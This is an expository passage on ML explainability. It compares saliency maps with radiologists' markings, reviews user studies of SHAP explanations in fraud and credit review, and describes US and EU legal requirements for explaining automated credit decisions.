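This isn't yet a way to find unknown faults. Training used 140 models whose faults were known, and each classifier was tested only on the type of cue it had been trained on. A developer checking a single model has no such collection, but can list plausible cues, compute attributions for images that contain them, and then edit those images to see whether the prediction changes.

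### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Saliency maps for medical images can also be compared with radiologists' markings of where a disease is visible. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, tested seven saliency methods this way for ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally located the conditions best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a radiologist who marked the same X-rays independently.

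The gap was largest for small areas and complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of this, which would be a fault of the map. But Grad-CAM also located a condition more accurately when the network was more confident, so some of the poor maps may be due to networks that had not properly recognised the disease.

A radiologist's annotation shows where the disease is, not what the network used. If a COVID-19 detector relies on a laterality marker, a faithful map should highlight the marker and therefore differ from the annotation. A map that highlighted the lungs would match the annotation better but hide the fault.

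When a saliency map highlights a different area from the one a radiologist would look at, editing the image can help show whether the mismatch comes from the model or the map. If covering the radiologist's area leaves the prediction unchanged but covering the highlighted area reverses it, the mismatch comes from the model. If the opposite happens, the map is wrong. The covering has to look reasonably natural, or the network may react to the patch itself.

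Agreement with experts doesn't prove that a model is sound either. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report that relevance maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important. A network in their system that picked out the lungs probably helped. Even so, they found signs that the system had learned peculiarities of its training data.

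### How people read SHAP charts

Data scientists can misread attributions too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using either SHAP or an interpretable model to explore data containing planted problems, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was ready to use.

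In fraud detection, researchers can measure whether explanations lead to better decisions, because they can often find out later which transactions were fraudulent. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) gave fraud analysts real transactions to review. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score lowered their accuracy. Adding an explanation from SHAP, LIME or a third method as well recovered only part of that loss.

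*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a larger study with 37 people, only five of them professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases of fraud, credit, income and health risk. Each participant saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values. Each chart used one of the researchers' eight versions of the value function, and participants didn't know which.

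No version reliably improved accuracy or shortened the slowest reviews, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. With the version that draws each absent feature separately from the data, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and the reported error implies a range from about 0.8 to 1.7. With ordinary marginal SHAP, the odds were 0.76 times those without an explanation, with a range from about 0.5 to 1.1.

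The effect on confidence was clearer. Conditional SHAP, a counterfactual version and a baseline of average values each raised participants' odds of reporting greater confidence by 49% to 58%. People who become more confident without becoming more accurate may rely too much on the model. Participants' accuracy also fell steeply as the model's error grew.

The study could also test whether common benchmark scores predict what people find useful. The table shows five of the versions. The odds for clarity are relative to the average explanation, and the odds for confidence are relative to no explanation.

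| Version | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Odds of "clear" | Odds of greater confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each absent feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Background limited to chosen outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

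People found the version with the best deletion score and the one with the best insertion score the most confusing. Across individual cases, none of the usual benchmark measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to use.

The benchmarks still have some value because they test whether attribution scores reflect the model, not whether a chart is easy to read. But a good deletion score is no reason to expect better decisions.

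### Reasons for refusing a loan in the United States

Lenders have a legal reason to use attributions. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons or to tell applicants that they can request them. A lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

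The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered and must include every principal one. It suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed.

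Suppose that the pass mark is 75 and a rejected applicant has 45 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 30 | −20 | 24 | −14 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 22 | −7 | 30 | −15 |
| Income | 20 | 28 | −8 | 22 | −2 |
| **Total** | **45** | **80** | **−35** | **76** | **−31** |

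When a score is a sum of separate points, these differences equal the marginal SHAP values, with either all applicants or those who narrowly passed as the background data. Both methods are acceptable, but the main reason is missed payments when the comparison is with all applicants and a short credit history when it is with those who narrowly passed.

Marginal SHAP therefore fits the US rule well for simple scorecards. Conditional SHAP is riskier because it can credit a feature the model never uses, in which case the lender would state a factor it had not considered. Averaging attribution scores over several trained models, as Caraker and colleagues propose, can also lead the lender to give a reason that was not the main one in the model that made the decision.

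The rule is harder to apply to models with interactions, because they don't assign separate points to each factor. The commentary accepts other methods that give results substantially similar to those of its two example methods, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity for such a model. SHAP is a reasonable choice, but using it doesn't guarantee compliance. The lender still has to turn a score into a specific and accurate statement.

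According to the commentary, US law is less demanding in one respect, because a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can list "length of residence" in a notice without adding that it was too short. SHAP's inability to show how a change would affect the decision therefore does not prevent a lender from meeting the rule, although it makes the notice less useful to the applicant.

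### What EU law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. This right can cover a credit score even if a bank makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it.

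In February 2025, the court explained what the information must include. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

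A list of SHAP values can show a lender which data the model used and how much each item contributed, but not how a different entry would have changed the decision. To find that out, the lender has to rerun the model with the changed entry.

The EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right specific to lending. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing. The consumer can also give their own view and request a review, and an attribution cannot replace either of these.

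The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It gives people affected by certain decisions a right to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, so the GDPR is a more settled basis for requesting an explanation.

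SHAP could help a bank identify the main elements of a decision, but it wouldn't show what role the system played in making it. The system's role depends on the bank's procedure, such as whether an employee reviewed the application and had the authority to overrule the score.
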